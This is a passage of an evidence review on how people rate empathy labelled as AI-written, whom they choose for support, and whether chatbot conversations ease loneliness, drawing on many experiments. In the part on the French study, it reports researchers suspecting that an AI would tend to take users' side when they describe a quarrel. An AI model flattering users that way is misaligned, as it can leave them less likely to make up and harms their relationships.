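Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes the first of these studies. About 725 participants each wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply that they were told would come from either an AI or another participant. GPT-4 wrote every reply, under instructions to express understanding, shared feeling and concern. Participants who believed a human had written the reply found it more empathic than those who believed an AI had (d = 0.34).

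Across the nine studies, participants also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after replies labelled human. The effect held when Rubin and colleagues varied the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the model that wrote them, so it isn't specific to GPT-4 and doesn't depend on a suspiciously quick answer. It came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

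Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated that first study as a class project with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. She recruited 348 people and kept 272 after removing those who failed an attention check, described nothing emotional or received an irrelevant reply. The human label again raised the empathy ratings (d = 0.47).

Zhao's write-up gives two pairs of averages. In the statistical output, the reply scores 8.46 out of 10 under the AI label and 9.15 under the human label, while the text gives 8.03 and 8.94. If people gave whole-number ratings, the first pair can only have come from 259 of the 272 participants. Zhao had planned to exclude extreme ratings, which probably explains the mismatch. The reply scores higher under the human label in both pairs. The margin of error is wide, so the larger d is not evidence that the label effect has grown since the original study. Even people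 who knew a machine had written the reply rated it above 8 on average.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found a similar effect for medical advice on a larger scale, with 2,280 participants across two studies. Participants all read the same four short exchanges, about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. In the first study, those who thought a doctor had written the answers rated them more empathic than those who thought an AI had (d = 0.27), and more reliable by about the same amount. Both differences appeared again in the second study, which used a sample representative of the UK population. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved.

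The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand, so they weren't giving AI lower marks for everything. They were also about as likely to save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers (18.5% for the AI and 19.3% for the doctor). *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy changed minds equally well whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label. This may be because people don't need a policy argument, such as one about college athletes' pay, to come from someone who cares about them.

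The standardised effect of the label on empathy, quality or feeling heard ranges from about 0.16 to 0.49 in the studies that report it or give enough information to calculate it. The lowest figure comes from the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, which used a weak label, and the highest from the study of feeling heard. The pooled authorship effect for hidden sources is 0.54. Subtracting the label effect from this would leave honestly labelled AI ahead by about 0.05 to 0.38, a small advantage at best. This estimate is rough because the two sets of numbers come from different people reading different texts, and the near tie for feeling heard falls outside the range.

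### When a person may have had help

Experiments label a message as written by either a person or a machine, but many messages are now written by both. A man who doesn't know what to say to a bereaved colleague may ask a chatbot for a draft, change a few words and send it under his own name. His colleague may wonder whether a machine wrote it, or may start to wonder the same about a letter that someone else wrote unaided.

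Rubin and colleagues found that, among participants who believed a person had replied to them, those who thought AI had helped rated the reply as less empathic and less supportive. Nobody had suggested to them that AI might have helped. This is a correlation, and it could run in either direction. Suspecting AI help may lower the ratings, or a reader who finds a reply cold or generic may conclude that a machine was involved. Zhao did not find a reliable correlation, though her sample was much smaller and her estimate pointed the same way. She wonders whether people have become more tolerant of AI help as it has become more common.

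Reis and colleagues provide better evidence of cause and effect, because they randomly assigned what participants were told about the source of the medical advice. A third were told that it came from an AI working with a doctor, who had revised and supplemented the AI's answers. They rated the advice no more empathic than participants who were told it came from an AI alone. Both labels lowered empathy ratings compared with the doctor label (d = 0.26 for the joint label and 0.27 for the AI label). The joint label was true, since a doctor had edited answers from ChatGPT and checked them for accuracy.

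A hospital that tells patients its doctors correct AI drafts may get no credit for the doctors' work. But the label in the study by Reis and colleagues described a chatbot's answer that a doctor had improved. Patients might respond better if a doctor wrote the message and a chatbot only tidied the grammar, though the study did not test this.

People who write without AI can also be rated lower if readers suspect they used it. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, ratings of human-written advice fell from 3.67 to 3.28 when false labels led participants to believe that AI had generated it. This drop of 0.39 was larger than the 0.18 drop for GPT-4's advice when it was correctly labelled, though the difference between the two drops may be due to chance.

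### Live conversations with a known partner

Almost all of this evidence comes from single written replies. In live conversation, it is harder to disguise the partner, and researchers have more often told people the truth. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues analysed, for example, no chatbot was presented as human. The chatbots got lower ratings for empathy than the human partners, but these ratings don't show how much of the gap came from the label.

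Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a larger test in which people talked about their own lives. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then assigned each participant a partner at random, regardless of their answer, and told them whether it was a person or an AI. The pairs chatted by text for five minutes. The human listeners and the AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) received the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

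Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had asked for the AI. The average difference between ratings of honestly labelled AI and human support can therefore hide two groups who react differently to the same disclosure. This difference between groups may also help explain why openly labelled AI replies did so well in Wenger and colleagues' study, where participants always received the source they had picked.

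Shi and colleagues randomised the partner and not the preference, so their experiments don't quite establish that letting people choose improves AI support, although the paper's title could suggest that it does. People who ask for an AI may differ in many ways from people who ask for a human. For instance, they may be more afraid of being judged or more used to chatbots. Giving everyone a choice would not make the people who ask for a human more like those who ask for an AI.

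People may also benefit just as much from a conversation they rate as less empathic. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which people confided in a partner for 25 minutes and gained emotional, psychological and relational benefits, whether they believed the partner was a person or a machine. Putting a trouble into words may bring some relief whoever is listening, and ratings of the listener's empathy would not measure that relief.

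## Which parts of empathy lose most value when they come from a machine

An AI label lowers ratings of a supportive message, but it may not lower every part of the message equally. Suppose the job-seeker with three rejections in a month has mentioned that she reached the final interview this time and that her parents are paying her rent. A reply could rest mainly on any one of the three components:

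| Component | Reply |
|---|---|
| Understanding | "You got to the final round, so you'd let yourself hope. And now you have to tell your parents, who are paying your rent." |
| Shared feeling | "My heart sank when I read this. I'm feeling it right along with you." |
| Concern | "I care about how you're doing. Send me your next application and I'll go through it with you tonight." |

The reply about her parents still describes her situation correctly if she learns that a chatbot wrote it. A reply that claims a sinking heart is harder to accept from a chatbot, because most people think chatbots have no feelings. The reply that expresses concern combines a feeling with an offer, and the evidence about concern is the most mixed.

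### Scoring the components separately

Researchers can write a separate reply for each component of empathy and measure how much the label changes its overall rating, or they can show people a single reply containing all three components and ask them to score each one.

In their third set of studies, Rubin and colleagues instructed a model to write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or concern. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that emphasised understanding got almost the same ratings whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them. Replies that emphasised shared feeling or concern seemed more empathic when participants thought a person had written them.

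This method spares participants from having to split one impression into parts. But replies written to different instructions may differ in more than the intended component. If the replies that emphasised understanding were cooler in tone, they had less warmth for an AI label to reduce.

Results were less consistent when participants gave three scores. The pattern appeared in Study 1b, as Zhao notes, but not in Study 1a, where each participant received one reply containing all three components. Participants in Study 1a also gave the three components similar scores on average, as would be expected if they had formed a single impression of the reply and repeated it three times. The label would then lower all three scores together.

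Zhao's own repeat of Study 1a did show the pattern. Participants who thought an AI had replied gave significantly lower scores for shared feeling and concern, but the gap for understanding was not significant (p = .078). With about 135 people in each group, that p-value corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for empathy overall. The AI label may well have lowered scores for understanding too, but by less. Finding one gap significant and another nonsignificant also doesn't establish that the two gaps differ. That requires a direct test of the difference, and Zhao's write-up gives no result for one.

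Zhao also measured positivity resonance, psychologists' term for something close to shared feeling. Participants rated how far they and the writer had a mutual sense of warmth and concern, of being energised, and of trust and respect. Ratings averaged 77.6 out of 100 when participants thought a person had replied and 69.7 when they thought an AI had (d = 0.37, compared with 0.43 in the original study). The AI label reduced the sense of a mutual bond but did not remove it.

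The study of feeling heard fits the same pattern, since the AI label lowered ratings of connection with the writer about three times as much as it lowered ratings of accuracy.

### Where the machine has no lead to lose

In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, the AI label had a modestly larger effect on shared feeling than on the other components of empathy. The label accounted for about 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation in shared feeling and about 2% in each of the others. Only the drop in shared feeling met the study's strict cutoff.

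In their first experiment, with the weaker label, there was hardly any difference between the components. The effects below come from the published averages on the five-point scale, leaving out the group that saw no label. As before, a positive honest gap favours the machine:

| | Authorship effect | Label effect | Honest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Shared feeling | −0.10 | 0.13 | −0.23 |
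| Concern | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The label lowered scores on each component by about the same amount, and none of the three label effects was statistically significant. The components differed in their authorship effects. GPT-4's advice scored well above the human advice on understanding, so it could lose 0.12 points and still score higher. It had no lead on shared feeling, so it scored lower than the human advice when both were honestly labelled. The second experiment also found no authorship effect for shared feeling, and the label effect there was larger. A machine can therefore do worst on shared feeling even when the label lowers all three scores equally.

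The results for concern are harder to interpret. Rubin and colleagues and Zhao found that the label lowered it, while Festor and colleagues found a smaller drop that did not meet their cutoff. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Festor and colleagues used one question for each component, and they acknowledge that Rubin and colleagues' longer questionnaire might have detected effects that theirs missed. Their question about concern asked whether the author seemed "motivated to engage empathetically", and a reader could agree that a chatbot seemed so without believing that it cares about anyone. Their readers were also judging advice for an imaginary friend, whereas participants in the other two studies had just described an emotional experience of their own.

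The question about shared feeling has the opposite problem. It also covered having experienced similar situations, so some readers may have given lower scores just because they knew a chatbot has never been through a breakup. The average score for text labeled as AI was still slightly above the scale's midpoint, perhaps because people were rating how the text sounded.

### What stock phrases do to a chatbot

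Two experiments in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) separated feeling sorry for someone from offering to help, which makes concern easier to interpret. Participants imagined having a chest pain that spread to their arms and got worse when they breathed or moved. They then described their symptoms to a scripted chatbot on a fictitious health website. The chatbot ended by giving three possible causes, with muscular tension the most likely and a heart attack the least.

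Seitz randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. They were identical except for three or four short phrases:

- **Feeling with the patient:** "I can well understand your concerns" or "I can empathize well with your situation now".
- **Feeling for the patient:** "I am sorry to hear that" or "I feel sorry for you".
- **Offering help:** "I will give my best to help you".
- **No empathy:** none of these phrases.

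Participants rated how warm the chatbot was, whether it seemed to be faking its identity or behaviour (which Seitz calls authenticity), and how willing they were to trust it. There were 355 participants in the first experiment. The second had 345 and gave the chatbot the name Jan and a photograph of a male doctor. In a third study, 361 people watched a video of a nearly identical text conversation, this time between a patient and a human doctor. The average scores were:

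| | Chatbot: warmth | Chatbot: authenticity | "Jan": warmth | "Jan": authenticity | Human doctor: warmth | Human doctor: authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Feeling with | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |
| Feeling for | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |
| Offering help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |

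Every kind of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer. But phrases about feeling with or for the patient also made it seem less authentic, by about a point in the first experiment and three quarters of a point in the second. Offering help made it seem about half a point less authentic in the first experiment and had no reliable effect in the second. The same phrases didn't make the human doctor seem less authentic.

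In the second experiment, the authenticity gap closed mostly because the name and photograph made the chatbot without empathy seem less authentic (from 5.45 to 4.97). Ratings for the helpful chatbot barely changed (4.90 and 4.82). The improvement therefore doesn't mean that a human face makes an offer of help more believable.

These gains and losses nearly cancelled out for trust. In the first experiment, each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and each extra point of authenticity with 0.28 more. For the phrases about feeling with the patient, the two changes work out as:

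warmth: +0.68 × 0.36 ≈ +0.24

authenticity: −1.02 × 0.28 ≈ −0.29

Overall trust did not differ reliably between the four versions in either experiment. The calculation is only suggestive about causes, because Seitz randomised the phrases and not the warmth or authenticity that people saw in them. People may have rated the chatbot as warmer because they already trusted it. The comparison with the human doctor is also loose, because those participants watched somebody else's conversation and Seitz removed anyone who thought the doctor was a chatbot. But within each study, the versions were designed to differ only in a handful of phrases, so the drop in authenticity is good evidence that people find some kinds of empathy less believable from a chatbot.

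### Showing understanding and claiming it

One of the phrases that made the chatbot seem fake was "I can well understand your concerns". This is some evidence against the idea that understanding keeps its value when people know it comes from an AI. But Seitz combined understanding and shared feeling in one version, because he thought them too hard to separate in writing, so the effect may not be due to understanding alone. The phrase also claimed understanding without showing it, since the scripted chatbot would have produced the same sentence whatever the patient was worried about.

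Interviews with chatbot users support this distinction. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, 21 American adults described what empathy meant to them, first in general and then from a chatbot. Their answers covered five parts of empathy: understanding, resonating (feeling what the other person feels), caring, expressing and helping. Participants credited a chatbot with understanding when it did things a stock phrase doesn't do, such as going beyond repeating their words, remembering earlier details, asking perceptive questions or recognising a feeling they hadn't stated.

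Most participants saw resonating and caring as the main boundary between humans and AI. One said that a person can relate what you are going through to something in their own life, while a chatbot understands it only "on a theoretical level". The researchers defined "most" as 55–74%, which is 12 to 15 of the 21 participants.

Participants did accept expressing and helping from a chatbot. Expressing included encouragement, validation and a nonjudgmental tone, while helping included practical advice and, when appropriate, disagreeing with the user. They therefore accepted only part of concern, as psychologists define it. They thought a chatbot could act for someone's benefit but couldn't care what happened to them. Seitz's results show a similar split, as offering help reduced the chatbot's authenticity less than feeling sorry did. This split may also explain why studies that give concern a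 single score disagree, because some questions make people think of the feeling and others of the effort.

The researchers chose only people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot at least once, and all 21 had used one for therapy or companionship, so the sample probably left out people who find the idea repellent. The interviews are therefore better evidence of where willing users draw the line than of how many people would draw it there. Still, the participants' acceptance was more than politeness, since they reported telling chatbots more sensitive things than they otherwise would have because the chatbots understood them in depth and were helpful.

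*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding and shared feeling separately. Fifty-seven people, who knew they were talking to an AI, each had 18 short exchanges with Gemini 2.0. The researchers instructed it to express minimal, medium or maximal understanding, combined with minimal, medium or maximal shared feeling. After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

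Raising the chatbot's understanding from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.53 points and usefulness by 0.75. Shared feeling had no detectable effect on either. It made the chatbot seem more human, by 0.46 points, and more similar to the participant, by 0.33, but more understanding also increased both, by about a third of a point each. Raising either understanding or shared feeling from medium to maximal made no reliable difference to trust or human-likeness.

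Everyone in this experiment knew the responses came from an AI, so it measures what each component of empathy adds under that label, not how much value the label removes. The results agree with other evidence that understanding keeps much of its value. They give less reason to think that shared feeling backfires, since trust didn't fall, though Kadambi and colleagues did not ask whether the chatbot seemed fake. The researchers assigned each person one of four topics, and two of them, biology and nineteenth-century American history, gave little reason for emotion. Shared feeling might matter more, for better or worse, to someone who had just lost a job.

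### The three replies under an AI label

The reply about the job-seeker's parents and the rent should lose the least value if she learns that a chatbot wrote it. The evidence suggests a drop between almost nothing and about 0.2 standard deviations. Machines also tend to start ahead of people on understanding, so the reply may still be better than what a typical person would have written. This depends on the details being right. If her parents aren't the problem, the reply has little else to offer, whereas a friend who guessed wrong might still get credit for caring.

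The reply about the sinking heart should lose the most value, and machines aren't reliably better than people at expressing shared feeling, which could have made up for the loss. "I'm feeling it right along with you" may even make the chatbot seem fake, as similar phrases did in Seitz's experiments. But she may still find some value in the reply. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, the drop for shared feeling was a third of a point on a five-point scale, and Seitz's participants still found the chatbot warmer when it used such phrases.

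In the reply that expresses concern, "I care about how you're doing" should lose nearly as much value coming from a chatbot as the line about a sinking heart, because it also claims a feeling. The offer to go through her next application should keep more of its value, because a chatbot can actually do that. Cutting the first sentence might therefore make a friend's message less warm but a chatbot's message more believable.

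## Whom people turn to for support, and what weeks of it do for loneliness

People rate a reply after they have read it, but the job-seeker with three rejections first has to decide whom to tell. A chatbot's well-worded replies can't help her if she never opens it. She may also use it every night for a month, and by then her opinion of any one message is a poor guide to how she is doing.

### Two decks of cards

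Wenger and colleagues studied how people choose between human and AI replies, using decks of cards accurately marked "HUMAN" or "AI". In the first study, 152 people imagined being in 20 painful situations and drew a reply to each. The next two studies repeated the task with 391 students. In the fourth, 148 people described three good and three bad experiences of their own and chose whether a human or an AI should answer each one, knowing they would later receive real replies to two of them.

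The last column shows how much higher participants rated the AI's replies on a seven-point scale. The ratings cover only empathy, except in the first study, where they also include how comforted and connected people felt.

| | Who wrote the human replies | Human source chosen | People who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 25% | 0.89 |
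| Study 2 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 16% | 0.83 |
| Study 3 | Selected amateurs and crisis responders | 62.1% | 11% | 0.18 |
| Study 4 (own experiences) | People recruited online | 58.4% | 26% | 0.26 |

In all four studies, people chose humans more often but rated the AI higher, which the researchers call the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was milder than the name suggests, since the average participant still picked the AI about two times in five. In the fourth study, fewer than half of participants chose a human for most of their experiences, and about a quarter split their choices evenly.

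The AI's lead also depended heavily on how good the human replies were. In the third study, the human replies came from writers whom Ovsyannikova and colleagues had selected for quality, and most of the lead disappeared. Participants also chose the human most often in that study. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the better replies may explain this, but the study also used a different set of situations, half of them happy.

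People also rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's ratings come from people who were willing to try it, in the situations where they wanted it. Five people in the first study and 13 in the third never picked the AI deck and so never rated it. The rest may have used the two decks for different things. If they chose the AI for experiences that mattered less to them, a satisfying reply would have been easier to give.

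In the first three studies, people made their choices while reading the replies, so they had many chances to find that they liked the AI's. They still chose the human deck more often. In the fourth study, they made all six choices before reading any replies, and they chose humans about as often as in the earlier studies. This suggests that a few well-liked replies do little to change whom people choose next. It would help to know whether choices changed between the first card and the twentieth.

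### What people will wait for

A chatbot replies immediately and a friend may not, so a fair test of which people prefer should include the wait. In two studies reported in *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, Rubin's team offered participants an immediate reply from an AI and asked how long they would wait for a human instead. In one study the human would write back, and in the other the human would only read about the participant's experience, without replying.

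Participants were willing to wait about as long for a human who would read without replying as for one who would reply, and some said they would wait up to two years. Those who chose to wait expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and leave them less lonely, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Those who took the AI's reply mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

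Saying you would wait two years for a stranger to read about your bad week is easier than doing it, so the longest answers probably shouldn't be taken literally. The willingness to wait for a silent reader is more interesting, because a silent reader writes nothing back. The people who would wait for one must have wanted something other than a well-written message, perhaps just for another person to know about their week.

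### When the human is a stranger

So far, people seem to modestly prefer humans to AI. But when Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or another participant, most chose the AI (75.5% in the first study, 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third).

Their expectations help explain this. On average, they expected a human to give more emotional support than a machine would (d = 0.43), but also to be more judgmental, and the second difference was larger (d = 0.71). People who chose the human, however, didn't expect a person to judge them any more than a machine would.

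Shi and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Wenger's because Wenger's participants were going to read one reply, whereas theirs were about to have a live conversation, in which a person's disapproval is easier to imagine. It may also matter that the human in their study was explicitly a stranger. In a later study by the same team, the question didn't specify a stranger, and more people preferred a human for personal matters. Many people may rank a friend first, a chatbot second and a stranger third, but none of these experiments included a friend as an option.

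After the five-minute chats with randomly assigned partners, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would turn to with a future emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers conclude that support from AI draws people towards AI, whether or not they wanted it.

The group sizes in the paper suggest a different emphasis. Before the conversation, about 68% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one, and so had about 62% of those assigned to a person:

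| | Wanted an AI before | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI | 68% | 70% |
| Talked to a person | 62% | 46% |

Talking to an AI barely changed the overall preference. Most of the gap opened because talking to a person made people less keen on the AI. The change within each row is less certain than the difference between the rows, because one question was about this conversation and the other was about a future one. Still, five minutes with a stranger seems to have made strangers more appealing. Participants found them much less judgmental than they had feared (d = 1.02), although those who had asked for a human got less emotional support than they had hoped for.

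A study of repeated use gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. The same team, working with OpenAI, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI only when the conversations were personal.

### Two weeks with Sam

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, followed 296 students through part of their first semester at university to see whether confiding in a chatbot makes people less lonely. Many students at that stage have left their old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*.

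For two weeks, one group texted another first-year student, chosen at random, every day. A second group texted a chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers wanted Sam to be as good a friend as software could be, so they told it to "listen actively and show empathy", according to 404 Media, and to help the student settle in. Students sent Sam eight to ten messages a day, and sent human partners about as many.

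Students answered a standard set of questions about feeling left out or lacking company before the study and again on day 15. Only those who had texted another student had become less lonely, and the chatbot Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Students reported less negative feeling after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but these improvements in mood didn't make them less lonely by day 15.

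The human partners did more than Sam to reduce students' loneliness, even though the researchers found that Sam's messages expressed more understanding and care. If loneliness depended mainly on how much empathy people receive, Sam's students should have benefited more.

The students' own messages may explain why they didn't. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner. Li told UBC News that a chatbot may offer its users plenty, but they "never have the chance to give something back". Talking another first-year through a failed exam can make a student feel that they matter to someone, and Li thinks the chatbot may not have been able to supply that feeling.

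The study didn't test this attractive explanation, because nobody assigned students to give more or less support. Human partners also differed from Sam in other ways. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a classmate can invite someone to a study group. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details to stay in touch. The human pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, whereas students who texted Sam had nobody to meet. One way to isolate the effect of giving support would be to have some human partners only listen and others only talk. If giving support explains the difference, the listeners should benefit more.

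The average student wasn't very lonely to begin with, which left limited room for improvement in any group. But students with human partners became less lonely, even though they started about as lonely as the others.

### Fifteen minutes of relief

Earlier experiments had found more favorable results for chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and measured how lonely they felt before and after. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to either the chatbot or the person. It rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. Watching YouTube made no reliable difference.

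Loneliness fell by about 10 points among the 32 participants who were told the chatbot was human and believed it. This is only weak evidence that labeling a chatbot as AI reduces the relief it gives, because the group was small and started out lonelier, so they had more room to improve.

The team then ran a longer study in which 314 people talked every day for a week to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before the chats and 30.7 after, and it fell after the chat on all seven days.

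However, the relief doesn't seem to have built up over the week. Loneliness also fell from day to day in both groups, by an estimated 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 points a day without it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like somebody checking in. People who used the chatbot each day got similar relief each time after the first, and there is little sign that they came to need it less.

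A further experiment with 1,381 people looked for the active ingredient by comparing three chatbots. One was a warm companion called Jessie. The second was a capable assistant that the researchers had told to stay formal and impersonal, and the third could handle only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar:

| | Fall in loneliness (out of 100) | Feeling heard (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm companion | 8.7 | 70.6 |
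| Impersonal assistant | 2.1 | 24.9 |
| Limited assistant | −0.5 | 11.5 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the impersonal assistant, so warm language matters, at least over 15 minutes. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 of those points. That figure is less certain, because the researchers varied the chatbot and not the feeling of being heard, and people whose mood has improved may rate the chatbot as a better listener.

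### A month of talking to a machine

In a survey by the French research centre CRÉDOC, 40% of those who used AI for emotional or relational purposes said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. A comparison like this isn't enough to show what longer use does, because the chatbots may have made people lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to see whether chatbot use precedes loneliness or follows it. Increased chatbot use predicted increased emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later disconnection. Both things may be happening,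 but because people chose how much to use a chatbot, something else, such as a divorce, could explain both their chatbot use and their loneliness.

Random assignment avoids this problem, and several teams have tried it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups didn't differ reliably in loneliness or in the health of their social lives at any point.

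The one difference along the way was that the Replika group reported a greater wish for company and support than the word-game group after one week and again after two, though the gap had gone by the end. The chatbot may have left them wanting more, or it may have reminded them to call somebody. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also said it had helped their relationships with family and friends more, but they didn't score any better on the questionnaire about their social lives. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

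The month-long study with OpenAI, in which personal conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI, also measured loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 981 participants ended the month very slightly less lonely, but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the researchers acknowledge that either change could have come from something else, such as the season or the holidays.

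People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. Longer use may not have caused this, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of time, and lonelier people may have had more free time. The researchers did assign the topic and whether people typed or spoke, so the effect of topic is better evidence. People assigned to personal conversations ended up very slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, with an estimated difference of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4.

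A much larger experiment points the same way. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) tracked 12,365 French adults, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual.

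Participants found the conversations pleasant, but by the end of the month they were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and they reported more depressive feelings. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. Nearly everything the researchers measured had moved in the wrong direction, though the differences may be small, since a sample of this size can reveal even very small ones.

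The plan for the study, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out two ways this could happen. Daily conversations about personal matters might keep people's minds on their problems, or the AI might take the place of human company. The researchers also suspected that when users described a quarrel, the AI would tend to take their side, which would leave them less likely to make up. The extra dinners eaten alone could mean that AI replaced some human company, or that people who had spent the afternoon going over a grievance didn't feel like going out. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't tell which.

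### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also had more contact with people in person and felt better supported.

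Hardly any of this can be due to machine empathy, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that they had started asking friends, family or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have put to the AI. Asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet also provides a few minutes of company, so an assistant can make people a little lonelier by replacing such conversations, even if it never tries to comfort anyone.

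Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see people. In a survey two weeks after the experiment, those who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, although nearly three in ten participants didn't respond. The effect is half the size that researchers conventionally call small, so it would matter mainly because so many people use these assistants.

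### Why the studies disagree

Side by side, the experiments look less contradictory than their headlines:

| | What people did | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatted 15 minutes a day for a week | Answering questions only | Lower just after each chat |
| Li | Texted a chatbot daily for two weeks | A one-sentence journal, or texting a peer | No lower than with the journal; fell only with the peer |
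| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted 10 minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | No reliable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Had personal conversations for four weeks | Open-ended conversations with the same AI | Very slightly higher |
| Fréget and colleagues | Had a personal conversation daily for four weeks | Life as usual | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for two weeks | Giving it up for a day | Lower |

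The results differ partly because the researchers asked about loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people within minutes of a friendly chat, whereas Li asked at the end of the two weeks. Li's study shows that both results can hold for the same people, because the students' mood improved after texting Sam but their loneliness did not change.

The choice of comparison group can also hide harm. Suppose a chatbot makes people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others. Ten minutes of Wordle takes up just as much time, so both of Guingrich and Graziano's groups would lose the same amount of company and the comparison would not show the harm. The French control group kept to their usual routines, so that experiment could detect lost company. But it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on one's troubles every day. That would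 take a third group who wrote about the same things in a diary for a month. The comparison of topics by Fang and colleagues is limited evidence that the habit causes some of the harm, since both groups talked to the same chatbot and only the subject differed.

Sample size explains some of the rest. With about 78 people in each group at the end, Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. Fréget and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The smaller study would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, so its null result doesn't contradict the French one.

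These experiments may also underestimate chatbots' benefits because participants talked to an AI daily at the researchers' request. Shi and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI compares well only for those who wanted it, and willing users might do better over a month too. Participants in the deactivation study were willing users and became less lonely without AI, but they mostly used it for work, so the study isn't a good test of how AI affects people who use it for comfort.

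The experiments give good evidence that a warm chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for a while, but no good evidence that weeks of talking to one leave people less lonely than they would have been without it. The French result makes mild harm more likely than lasting benefit for the average adult, though I'd want to see it repeated with a diary group before blaming the AI's replies.

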